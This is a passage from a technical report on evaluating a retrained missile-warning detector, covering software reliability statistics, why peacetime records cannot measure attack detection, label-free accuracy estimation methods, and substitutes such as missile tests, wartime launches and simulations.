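The third assumption, unchanged software, is the hardest to meet for a detector that exists because of retraining. If each version needs its own record, that record can be no longer than the time until the next retraining. With quarterly retraining, the best possible result is a quarter without false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 12 false alarms a year. Yearly retraining allows a limit of 3 a year, and retraining every two years, with each new batch of satellites, allows 1.5. Even if forty quarterly versions all had clean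 records over a decade, the newest would have only three months of evidence of its own. Replaying old recordings through a new version can recover part of the lost evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why a cautious assessor might give the new version no credit for the old one's record, even after an ordinary bug fix. A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper bound on how much harm that fault does. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. The same concern applies to retraining, which can change far more than a bug fix does.

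Starting from zero is lenient in one respect, however, because it also erases the failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright. In one calculation, a program needs to pass 4,602 tests without a failure to support 99% confidence that it will pass the next 46. If it fails once, it needs 9,229 tests in total. If that failure comes on test 1,000, a team that fixes the fault and starts again from zero would finish at test 5,602. If the team instead keeps the whole record and gives itself no credit for the fix, it would need another 3,627 tests.

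A clean record is weaker evidence when developers have restarted the test after earlier false alarms. If a candidate gives a false alarm every 40 days on average, and retraining it after each one doesn't improve it, each version has a 13.5% chance of a clean 80-day run. The chance that at least one of ten versions succeeds is 77%. Approvers should therefore ask how many versions came before the one with the clean record. For a retrained detector, they could reasonably demand both a full run of its own and the longer total that Littlewood and Wright's method requires, since the new version might be worse than the old.

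### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In the early 1990s two papers argued that this arithmetic makes it impossible to establish very high reliability by testing. Both addressed requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins with no useful knowledge, they found that after a time t₀ without failure,

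P(no failure in a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, then, the chance of a second is 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

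Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the tests would take. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had dropped steeply as testers removed bugs. On that trend, reaching the target failure rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

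Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing would take just 1.3 years for a system that receives only one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A warning detector that sees about 27 events a day looks fairly similar, but however fast the computer, testers can run only as many real events as the sensors have recorded, and there may be few recordings from the newest satellites.

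A missile-warning detector's false-alarm rate can be impractical to demonstrate even when the record required is far shorter than a billion hours. One false alarm in ten years is about 1 in 88,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as only moderate reliability, but showing that rate takes 30 years without a false alarm.

The arithmetic in both papers holds up well, but people have drawn stronger conclusions from it than it supports. One engineer, to whom Jones (2025) replied in the online exchange *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, said the 1993 paper had shown that statistics can't establish safety above the lowest of the four standard safety levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already rejected readings of this kind. They still thought their basic message was right, but they had never set a fixed numerical limit, and they called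 it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, though assessors then had to worry about whether the simulator was correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

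One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British guideline for nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. In missile warning, the crew and the radars provide that protection. If the candidate gives three false alarms a year and the crew stops 99% of them, one gets past the crew about every 33 years. Someone would then have to justify the 99% figure, and a sealed shadow run provides no evidence about crews.

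### Adding a few stated beliefs

The main reply to the two papers is to accept their arithmetic and add other evidence, such as how carefully the developers worked or how well an earlier version performed. In Bayesian terms, this evidence goes into the prior. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can defend that much detail. An assessor who has good reason to be 90% sure that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 may have no idea how likely it is to be below 1 in 50,000.

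In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only the statements about the prior that they can defend. They then update every prior that fits those statements with the test record and report the worst result. They don't have to believe the prior that produces it.

This caution can add years of testing. The 4,602 tests in Littlewood and Wright's calculation come from a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, which are below 1 in a million, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those three probabilities requires 46,861 tests for the same prediction. At 10,000 events a year, the program would need 4.7 years without a failure, instead of five and a half months, to support 99% confidence that the next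 46 events, which is less than two days of operation, will also be free of failures. If the upper boundary were above about 1 in 4,600 instead of at 1 in 10,000, a single failure would make the prediction impossible to support, however many tests the program then passed.

These numbers are a poor guide to how long a real run should last. They come from a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, which implies a 99% chance that the detector's failure rate is above 1 in 100, and hardly anyone would believe that of a carefully built detector. But the numbers are good evidence that using a convenient distribution to complete partial beliefs can make the required testing time look ten times shorter.

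Doubts about independence can have a stranger effect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, good test results will eventually reduce it. An invented example shows how this can happen. An assessor considers three possibilities:

| Possibility | Initial probability |
|---|---|
| A good detector, with independent errors on 1 event in 100,000 | 94% |
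| A bad detector, with independent errors on 1 event in 100 | 5% |
| A bad detector that usually makes no errors, but never stops once it starts | 1% |

After 1,000 clean events, the first kind of bad detector is practically impossible, and the assessor is 99% confident that the detector is good. The second kind remains possible because it can produce a clean record of any length. A good detector would average five errors in 500,000 events, so a clean record that long is evidence for the second kind, and confidence that the detector is good falls to 39%. Collecting that many events would take 50 years at 10,000 a year, so during a real shadow run confidence would level off at about 99%.

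### Replacing a detector with one thought to be better

A warning organization knows a lot about its baseline and has some reason to think the candidate is an improvement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows what an assessor can conclude from that.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. There is a 1% chance that the first belief is wrong. In the worst case, that 1% falls entirely within the 90%, so both beliefs hold together with a probability of only 89%. In the other 11% of cases, the new system could fail every time. Before any tests, its expected failure probability could therefore be as high as

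1 − (0.90 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.111

So even strong beliefs about the old system and the improvement allow an expected failure on one demand in nine. Tests quickly improve on this, because a system that fails every time can't pass even one. Let M be the 0.89, let p be the 0.001, and let z be the failure probability in the bad 11% of cases. After n tests without failure, the worst expected value is the largest that any z above p can give in

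[(1 − M) z(1 − z)ⁿ + M p(1 − p)ⁿ] / [(1 − M)(1 − z)ⁿ + M(1 − p)ⁿ]

A large z would mean frequent failures, but such a system would probably not have passed the tests. The worst z balances these two effects. The result is 0.0051 after 10 tests, 0.00104 after 1,000 and 0.001 after 10,000. It never goes below 0.001, because the assessor has not ruled out that the old system fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 and the new one is exactly as good.

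The same formula works for false alarms if each harmless event counts as a test. Suppose the baseline gave 30 false alarms in 100,000 events over ten years. The assessor can then be 99% confident that the baseline's rate is below about 4.5 in 10,000 events, or 4.5 a year. The table compares what a clean run alone proves about the yearly false-alarm rate with the worst expected yearly rate when the assessor also has some confidence that the candidate is no worse than the baseline.

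| Clean run | 95% limit from the run alone | Worst expected rate, 90% confident | Worst expected rate, 50% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 365 | 9.8 | 39 |
| 80 days | 14 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 year | 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

A 95% limit and an expected rate are different quantities, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the first row shows how much the result of a short run depends on the assessor's prior belief. Three days of data can support a figure of about ten false alarms a year only because the assessor was already 90% confident in the candidate, and the figure is four times as high if that confidence drops to 50%. After a year, the belief hardly matters. By then the assessor can't get below the baseline's 4.5 a year and would do better to rely on the run alone.

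Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can get below such a floor by assigning some probability to the old system being perfect. In their example, 50% confidence that it is perfect lowers the worst expected value after 10,000 tests to 0.000037. A missile-warning baseline that has already given false alarms can't be perfect, so the assessor would need a more detailed account of how low its false-alarm rate might be.

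Even with such an account, it is easy to be too optimistic. Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old. Littlewood and colleagues found that using the old system's prior for the new one, then updating it with the new test results, can understate the risk of failure. For one such prior, this method gives an expected failure probability of 0.000009 after 100,000 clean tests, while the worst case is 0.000026. Clean tests make high failure rates less credible in both calculations, but more slowly in the worst case.

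### What could justify the belief that the candidate is no worse

Regulators already rely on beliefs of this kind. The FDA can approve a new medical device because it is substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on such a belief, and the values in their own examples are only illustrative.

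For a bug fix, they suggest that 50% is cautious, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. That figure may not be cautious for a mature detector. Littlewood and Strigini describe large systems that had been fixed so many times that the next fix was as likely to do harm as good. A baseline with years of service may be near that point, and retraining is a bigger change than a fix.

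The organization's own history would be better evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about how well a development method works. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successful retrainings in a row would bring that chance to 90%. With quarterly retraining that would take two years, but each success would need its own evidence, and a quarter is too short to provide much. The formula also assumes that the next retraining resembles the earlier ones, which might not be true of a retraining for a new kind of satellite.

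The paired comparison can also help. If 40 independent false alarms come only from the baseline and 15 only from the candidate, an assessor has good reason to be confident that the candidate is no worse in those conditions. But they can't also use the same events in the formula as a clean test record. That would count the evidence twice, and 15 false alarms are not a clean record anyway. An earlier shadow run could support the belief that the candidate is no worse, and a later one could supply the test record, as long as nobody retrains the candidate in between.

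Littlewood and colleagues also warn that if a component's specification is wrong, a new component that meets it more reliably can make the whole system worse. Similarly, a candidate that matches its training labels more closely could make the warning system worse if some of those labels are wrong.

The strongest grounds for confidence about false alarms come from the system's design. If engineers add a check to an old system without changing anything else, they can be nearly certain that it won't become worse at whatever the check covers. A warning organization could require both detectors to agree before an alarm goes out. The pair could not give more false alarms than the certified detector does now, and showing this would take hardly any testing, but the pair could miss more attacks. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this problem with an alarm system, where the risk depends on missed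 alarms as well as false ones, so a replacement is easy to assess only if it imitates the old detector almost perfectly.

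## Why peacetime data cannot measure the chance of detecting an attack

A long peacetime run can show that a candidate rarely gives false alarms, but not what fraction of attacks it would detect. Because the record contains no attacks, every possible detection probability fits it equally well.

### The missing half of the likelihood

Let s be the candidate's detection probability and α its false-alarm rate per event. Suppose a record contains n₁ attacks, of which the candidate reports x, and n₀ harmless events, of which it wrongly reports k as attacks. If the events are independent, the likelihood, meaning the probability of this record for given values of s and α, is proportional to

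s^x (1 − s)^(n₁ − x) × α^k (1 − α)^(n₀ − k)

Everything about attacks comes before the multiplication sign. In peacetime n₁ and x are both zero, so that part equals 1 whatever the value of s. The likelihood becomes

α^k (1 − α)^(n₀ − k)

and s has dropped out. In the earlier invented year of 10,000 harmless events, the candidate gave 20 false alarms. If its true rate is 20 in 10,000, the chance of exactly that result is about 8.9%. The chance is the same for a candidate that would catch 99% of attacks as for one that would catch 10%, and a century of peace would not favor either. Statisticians call a quantity like s non-identifiable.

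Recording peacetime events in more detail doesn't help analysts estimate the chance of detecting an attack. If they add the baseline's outputs, the likelihood includes the probabilities of the four pairs of outputs on a harmless event, but not on an attack. If they log every score, they learn only how scores vary on harmless events. A more complicated formula that allows for clusters of false alarms doesn't contain s either.

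The peacetime record can change an assessor's beliefs about detection only if the assessor already thinks the false-alarm rate is related to the chance of detection, and then only through the relation they assumed. Suppose an assessor considers three explanations of what retraining did and thinks them equally likely.

| Explanation | Expected false alarms a year | Detection probability | Probability after a year with 20 false alarms |
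|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate separates plumes from glare better | 20 | 97% | 50% |
| The candidate has a higher threshold | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Nothing important changed | 45 | 95% | Almost 0 |

The year's record rules out the third explanation but does not help distinguish between the other two. The assessor's average estimate of the detection probability falls from 90.7% to 88.5%, even though the candidate gave fewer than half as many false alarms as the baseline. If the assessor had started with different beliefs, the same record could have raised the estimate.

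### A detector that never reports an attack

A program that outputs "no attack" whatever the input would have given no false alarms in the invented year, against 45 for the baseline and 20 for the candidate. Its McNemar statistic against the baseline, with the continuity correction, would be (45 − 1)² / 45 ≈ 43, far above the candidate's 10.5. It would agree with the baseline on 99.55% of events and rank first in any comparison based on false alarms alone.

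Nobody would submit such a program, but raising a threshold moves a real detector part of the way toward it. In a simple model, harmless events have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacks have the same distribution with a higher mean μ. The detector reports an attack when the score is above a threshold t, so

α = 1 − Φ(t) and s = 1 − Φ(t − μ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. A baseline that gives 45 false alarms in 10,000 events and catches 95% of attacks has t ≈ 2.61 and μ ≈ 4.26. The table shows what happens if engineers change only the threshold.

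| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 events | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 45 | 95% |
| 2.88 | 20 | 92% |
| 3.72 | 1 | 70% |
| Too high for any score to reach | 0 | 0% |

A candidate that separates attacks better, with μ = 5, would also give 20 false alarms at a threshold of 2.88, but it would catch 98% of attacks. Peacetime scores contain no information about μ, so they can't distinguish this candidate from the detector in the table's second row. An evaluation therefore needs at least one test that the silent program would fail. The candidate's 20 false alarms don't provide that test, because they prove only that it can report an attack, not that it would report a real one.

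### How far the two detectors can differ on attacks

Some of what the organization knows about the baseline can carry over to the candidate. Let b be the share of attacks that only the baseline would report and c the share that only the candidate would report. They disagree on a fraction d = b + c of attacks, and their detection probabilities differ by c − b. Since neither share can be negative,

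|s(candidate) − s(baseline)| ≤ d

If the baseline catches 95% of attacks and the two detectors disagree on 3% of attacks, the candidate catches between 92% (if it misses every attack on which they disagree) and 98% (if the baseline misses them all). Uncertainty about the baseline's detection probability widens the range. If that probability could be anywhere from 90% to 97%, the candidate's could be from 87% to 100%.

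The shadow run cannot supply d, the rate at which the two detectors disagree on attacks, because it contains only harmless events. The detectors disagreed on 55 of 10,000 such events, or 0.55%, and using that figure for d would put the candidate's detection probability between 94.45% and 95.55%. The silent program disagrees with the baseline on only 45 of those events, so the same calculation would put its detection probability above 94%, when it is actually zero. On attacks, the silent program would disagree with the baseline 95% of the time.

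If attacks make up a share π of all events, the overall rate of disagreement is

π × d(attacks) + (1 − π) × d(harmless events)

In peacetime π is zero, so the record measures only how often the detectors disagree on harmless events. They are likely to disagree more often on attacks, because most harmless events score far below both thresholds. In the normal model, raising the threshold from 2.61 to 2.88 changes the output on 0.25% of harmless events but on 3.4% of attacks, nearly 14 times as often.

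The bound is useful only with inputs that represent attacks. If the detectors gave the same output on each of 99 such inputs, drawn at random from the kinds of attack that matter, analysts could be 95% confident that d was below 3%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Peacetime data contains no attacks, and every event in it already has the label that matters here, "no attack". Researchers have developed many ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels, but these methods can't make up for the missing attacks. They look attractive for a shadow run because it produces far more data than adjudicators can check.

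Even when only the labels are missing, these methods depend on assumptions. Suppose faint signals used to make up 10% of events, half of them were launches, and a detector labels all of them "no launch" but makes no other errors. It is wrong on 5% of events. If faint signals now make up 20% of events, its error rate is 10% if half of them are still launches, but 5% if all the extra ones are glare. The unlabeled data look the same in both cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that old labeled data and new unlabeled inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if further assumptions fix how likely each label is for each input. Missile warning is harder still, because there are no inputs from an attack, even unlabeled ones.

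The classic method comes from medicine. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, evaluated two imperfect tests without knowing who was ill. They applied both tests to everyone in two populations where the disease was not equally common. They assumed that each test had the same error rates in both populations and that, among people with the same true state, the tests made independent errors. That leaves six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a miss rate for each test, and the prevalence in each population. Each population provides three independent counts, so there are six equations. For example, the chance that both tests are positive is

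θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

where θ is the prevalence, β₁ and β₂ are the miss rates, and α₁ and α₂ are the false-positive rates.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second missed 3.1%. The estimates were close to the rates in 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, where the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

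The sanatorium supplied most of the information about missed cases, and missile warning has no comparable source. If θ is zero in both populations, the first term of the formula, which contains the miss rates, disappears. The prevalences are then equal, which violates the assumption that they differ. Hui and Walter describe some of the unknowns as "nonestimable" when the two populations give identical results, as two attack-free populations would apart from chance. Chance differences might still produce an answer, but it would reflect only noise.

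Their equations also have a second solution that swaps the ill and the healthy. In missile warning, the swapped solution would mean that all 10,000 events were attacks and the baseline missed 99.55% of them. Only outside knowledge rules this out. Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar limit for their pairs of contradictory statements. Swapping which statement is true can turn a correct agreement between two models into a shared error without changing any of their answers.

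A third detector wouldn't solve the problem. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three independent tests on one population give seven free counts for seven unknowns. When nobody is ill, there are still seven of each, but the three detection probabilities don't affect any of the counts.

Hui and Walter's method could in principle estimate how often the detectors miss ordinary launches by comparing a region that has many launches with one that has few. But the method assumes that the detectors make independent errors, and two infrared detectors probably don't. It also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, finds that measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points would take 50,000 samples. At the rate in the invented example,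 collecting that many events would take five years.

Adding some labels often fixes such models. In a simulation from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a model without labels overestimated the share of positive items by 21 percentage points when the two classes were hard to separate. With labels for 10% of the items, the estimate was about right. Labeling a peacetime record, even all of it, would only add cases of "no attack".

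Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, work from how often classifiers agree. If two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of cases, then on a yes-or-no question they agree at a rate of

1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

If the classifiers' errors are independent, e₁₂ is e₁ × e₂, so three classifiers give three equations for three unknown error rates. The method also assumes that each classifier is right more than half the time. On a task of sorting phrases into categories such as "river", the errors were not independent, and the estimates were off by an average of 2.82 percentage points. Adding a fourth classifier and looking for the solution with the least dependence between errors reduced the average deviation to 0.49 points.

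These are impressive results, but the method estimates the overall error rate, which is

e = π(1 − s) + (1 − π)α

With no attacks, e equals α, so even a perfect application of the method would only produce error rates of 0.45% and 0.2%, which the organization already knows from counting false alarms. On peacetime data, a candidate that would miss 90% of attacks easily meets the requirement to be right more than half the time. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) also criticizes the method for reducing all possible output patterns to one number, the rate of agreement. However, keeping the full patterns leads back to the problem in Hui and Walter's equations.

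### Newer methods for neural networks

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the disagreement between two training runs of the same neural network can be enough to estimate its error. They trained pairs of networks to recognize objects in small photographs and counted how often each pair disagreed on new, unlabeled photographs. When the two networks had different training photographs and different random starting points, they disagreed on 34.8% of the new photographs, and their average error rate was 33.6%. When only the starting points differed, the figures were 30.7% and 33.7%.

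The result is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on a share ε of cases could disagree on any share from 0 to 2ε. Jiang and colleagues explain it by calibration. Suppose that, for a certain set of inputs, a share q of many trained networks label each input as class A and the rest label it as class B. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). If the networks as a group are calibrated, a share q of these inputs really are class A. The networks that answered B are wrong on those inputs and the networks that answered A are wrong on the rest, so the average error rate is also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

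Calibration fails when one class is absent. If 1% of retrained versions report an attack on a certain kind of event, calibration would require 1% of those events to be attacks, and in peacetime none are. The true error rate on these events is 1%, but two randomly chosen versions disagree 1.98% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a poor estimate of false alarms and provides no estimate of missed attacks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration in a new setting requires labeled data, which would defeat the purpose of the method.

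Other researchers calculate only an upper limit on the error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the one under test on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The limit is the error rate on the old data, plus the increase in disagreement from old data to new, plus an allowance for sampling. It holds if the tested classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases no more than its disagreement with the critic. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found the critic too pessimistic where old and new data overlap, so they gave its disagreements there less weight. The table gives their results for networks trained without a technique designed to make old and new data look alike.

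| Method | Average error in the estimated accuracy | Share of estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the network's own confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| Counting confident outputs (Garg and colleagues) | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Critic (Rosenfeld and Garg) | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Critic with overlap discounted (Mishra and Liu) | 11.9 points | 93% |

For a safety decision, the critics are preferable because they rarely make a classifier look better than it is. But in missile warning, the new data would be peacetime events. A critic can assign other labels to those events, but it can't put an upper limit on the candidate's errors on a signal that the sensors never received. *Suitability Filter*, a 2025 method that tests for a drop in accuracy on a user's unlabeled data, also needs a representative sample of those data.

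In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the closest application to missile warning. They used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China, made over about three days as the sea grew rougher or calmer. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70. Methods based on the detector's confidence were off by 27 to 32 percentage points on average, because the detectors stayed confident when they were wrong. The new method was off by 2.17 points.

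The method estimates a detector's error rate by comparing the mix of classes in its outputs with that in its training data. If 20% of the training examples were targets and the detector now reports targets in only 5% of cases, it is probably missing some. This assumes that the true proportions have hardly changed, which is reasonable when only the state of the sea differs. The estimate goes badly wrong if a class disappears. Suppose 5% of a warning detector's training examples are attacks and it then runs in peacetime. The basic version of the method would estimate an error rate of 5% for a perfect detector that confidently reports no attacks, and zero for one that confidently gives false alarms on 5% of events.

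A few labeled examples can be enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy when the data include both classes. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average from only 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled examples. The method models how several classifiers' scores are distributed within each class. It requires labeled and unlabeled examples from the same source, and a peacetime source would contain no attacks.

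The alternative is to collect labels in the new setting. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that halving the margin of error for a class takes about four times as many labeled examples of that class. If examples arrive in a mixed stream, evaluators also have to wait for enough members of each class to appear. In peacetime there are no attacks to label, however long evaluators wait.

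### What peacetime faults imply about attacks

Even if the algebra is correct, peacetime data can still be evidence about detection in an attack, because the same sensors and software would process data from both test flights and attacking missiles. If a shadow run shows that the candidate has lost its ability to recognize faint launches, it will probably also miss faint missiles in an attack. This inference relies on the shared cause to link beliefs about peacetime detection to beliefs about detection in an attack, because the likelihood can't supply that link.

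To make the argument exact, split detection into two steps. Let r(x) be the chance that the candidate recognizes a launch of kind x as a launch, and w(x) the chance that it then correctly labels it as part of an attack. If attacks contain a share m(x) of each kind, the detection probability per missile is

s = Σ m(x) × r(x) × w(x)

Peacetime launches provide evidence about r(x) for the kinds of missile that fly in peacetime, but almost none about w(x), because none of them is an attack. A candidate that labeled every launch "other launch" would always be right in peacetime.

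Since w(x) can't exceed 1, the recognition rates set an upper limit on detection. Suppose the candidate recognizes 80% of faint launches and 99% of the rest, and 30% of the missiles in an attack would be faint. It could then detect at most 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 93%, of the missiles. The recognition rates set no lower limit above zero. A peacetime fault can therefore be a strong reason to reject a candidate, but the absence of faults is a much weaker reason to accept it.

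The argument is strongest for broken processing. If a new image format causes the software to drop every frame from one satellite, the frames are lost before classification, so the fault would impair detection of an attack as much as detection of a test flight. The Toronto hospital found a similar fault in its silent trial, when a change in image format contributed to its model's collapse.

It takes more data to establish whether the candidate has lost sensitivity to faint launches. If it has a 20% chance of missing each one and radar confirms 40 during the run, the chance that it detects all 40 is about 1 in 7,500, so analysts would almost certainly notice a miss. If radar confirms only five, the chance that it detects them all is 33%. Detecting all 40 would be evidence against this fault and can reasonably raise an assessor's confidence in the candidate. The size of that increase should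 depend on how likely the assessor thought the fault was and how many attacks they thought it would cause the candidate to miss.

A changed threshold is harder to interpret. Suppose the candidate scores all harmless events half a unit lower than the baseline does. If retraining lowered attack scores by the same amount, detection in the normal model would fall from 95% to 87%. If it lowered only the scores of harmless events, the candidate would be an improvement. The peacetime record would be the same either way, so engineers have to find out why the scores fell. A changed scaling constant that applies to every input would suggest that attack scores fell too.

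Each of these inferences depends on assumptions that the record alone cannot support. One is that engineers have identified the right cause of the misses. If all nine launches that the candidate missed were both faint and fired from submarines, either feature could be the cause. Replaying the recordings with brighter plumes would help show which one it was, as long as the altered recordings are realistic.

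The features the candidate learned to use also matter. Suppose that in the training examples, attacking missiles usually head for North America and usually come from known missile fields. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives a short proof that such data alone can't show which of two features is essential and which is only a shortcut. When the two features conflict, the right answer if the first is essential is the opposite of the right answer if the second is. A classifier's accuracies in these cases under the two assumptions therefore add up to 1, so under one of them it is right at most half the time. People know that the heading matters more than the launch site, but they may overlook subtler shortcuts, such as the unnaturally smooth brightness of a simulated plume.

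The argument also assumes that the candidate would respond to a given launch the same way in an attack as in peacetime. A real attack could bring hundreds of launches within minutes, along with jamming or damage to satellites. A detector that handles single launches well might merge several into one, run out of memory or lose the data it needs. Years of peacetime operation might not reveal any of these failures.

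The premise about the mix of launches, m(x), is the most doubtful because an opponent chooses the mix. Suppose the candidate would detect 60% of attacking missiles that a satellite views at a shallow angle and 99% of the rest, and 2% of peacetime launches are viewed at a shallow angle. With the peacetime mix, it would detect 98.2% of attacking missiles. An opponent who launched only from places that the satellite views at a shallow angle could reduce this to 60%. The same choice weakens the bound on disagreement. If the detectors disagree on 3% of attacking missiles in an average mix, an opponent might launch only missiles of that kind, which the baseline would detect and the candidate would miss.

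An opponent can also influence the evidence by keeping a missile or flight path out of its tests, so that the shadow run never includes it. Its ability to exploit this is limited, because it doesn't see the sealed log and may not know where the candidate is weak. It also has to attack with the missiles it owns, and a tactic it has never tested may fail. But an organization can't safely assume that the candidate's weaknesses will stay secret throughout its service. It should judge the candidate by the worst kind of launch an opponent could plausibly choose, and there may be few or no examples of such a launch in peacetime.

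## Substitutes for real attacks: missile launches, recordings and simulations

The peacetime record contains no attacks, so evidence about detection has to come from events that resemble attacks. The table lists these substitutes, roughly from most to least realistic.

| Substitute | What it can test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Missile tests | Detecting, typing and tracking a single missile | Many launches at once, aimed at North America |
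| Missiles fired in wars | The same for dozens or hundreds of missiles, and the speed of reporting | Intercontinental range and most strategic missile types |
| Space launches | Detecting a bright plume and labeling it as harmless | A weapon |
| Replayed recordings | Whatever the original event tested, but with a new version of the detector | Anything the sensors didn't record |
| Simulated attacks | Every stage in the software, including the attack label | Anything the simulator's developers left out or got wrong |

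The correct label for every real launch in the table is "other launch", so only a simulation or an altered recording can test whether the detector applies the label "attack on North America" when it should.

### Missile tests

A country that tests its own missile knows what the warning satellites should have detected. In June 2024 the United States fired two unarmed Minuteman IIIs, its land-based nuclear missile. Each reentry vehicle, the part that would hold a warhead, flew about 4,200 miles to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific (Stassis, 2024, *US test-fires two unarmed Minuteman III ballistic missiles*). Analysts can compare the candidate's estimates of launch time, missile type and landing point with the test range's measurements. These tests differ from a real attack, though, because no opponent would fire a Minuteman and the missiles flew away from North America.

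Foreign tests involve the missiles the system is meant to detect, but analysts know less about what happened in them. *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2026), a statement to the Senate by the head of that command, reports that North Korea tested the Hwasong-16, an intermediate-range missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle, in the year before March 2026. Data from that launch could show whether the candidate recognizes that type of missile, but would be less useful for judging whether it recognizes an intercontinental missile, which has larger motors. Whiting also reports that China unveiled a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, in September 2025. Until the satellites record one in flight, analysts can only estimate what its plume looks like.

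### Missiles fired in recent wars

Whiting told the Senate that Space Command's sensors detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025, which is about 16 a day. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) gives rougher official figures for Mission Delta 4, the Space Force unit responsible for missile warning: thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events tracked in the two years to July 2025. The earlier invented example of 10,000 events in a year is therefore plausible.

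These figures count only what the system detected. If it had missed another 60 launches in 2025, the published total would have been the same. To calculate a detection rate, analysts need a list of launches from another source, such as radar tracks or the defending country's own count.

Iran's attacks on Israel include some of the largest raids on record. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* and its sequel, *‘Even Better’*, draw on interviews with warning crews to describe the two attacks of 2024. Whiting gives a figure for the war of June 2025. Space War's *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday* covers the first exchange of fire after a truce in April 2026.

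| Attack | What Iran fired |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones |
| October 2024 | About 200 ballistic missiles |
| June 2025 | Over 500 ballistic missiles, in salvos during a 12-day war |
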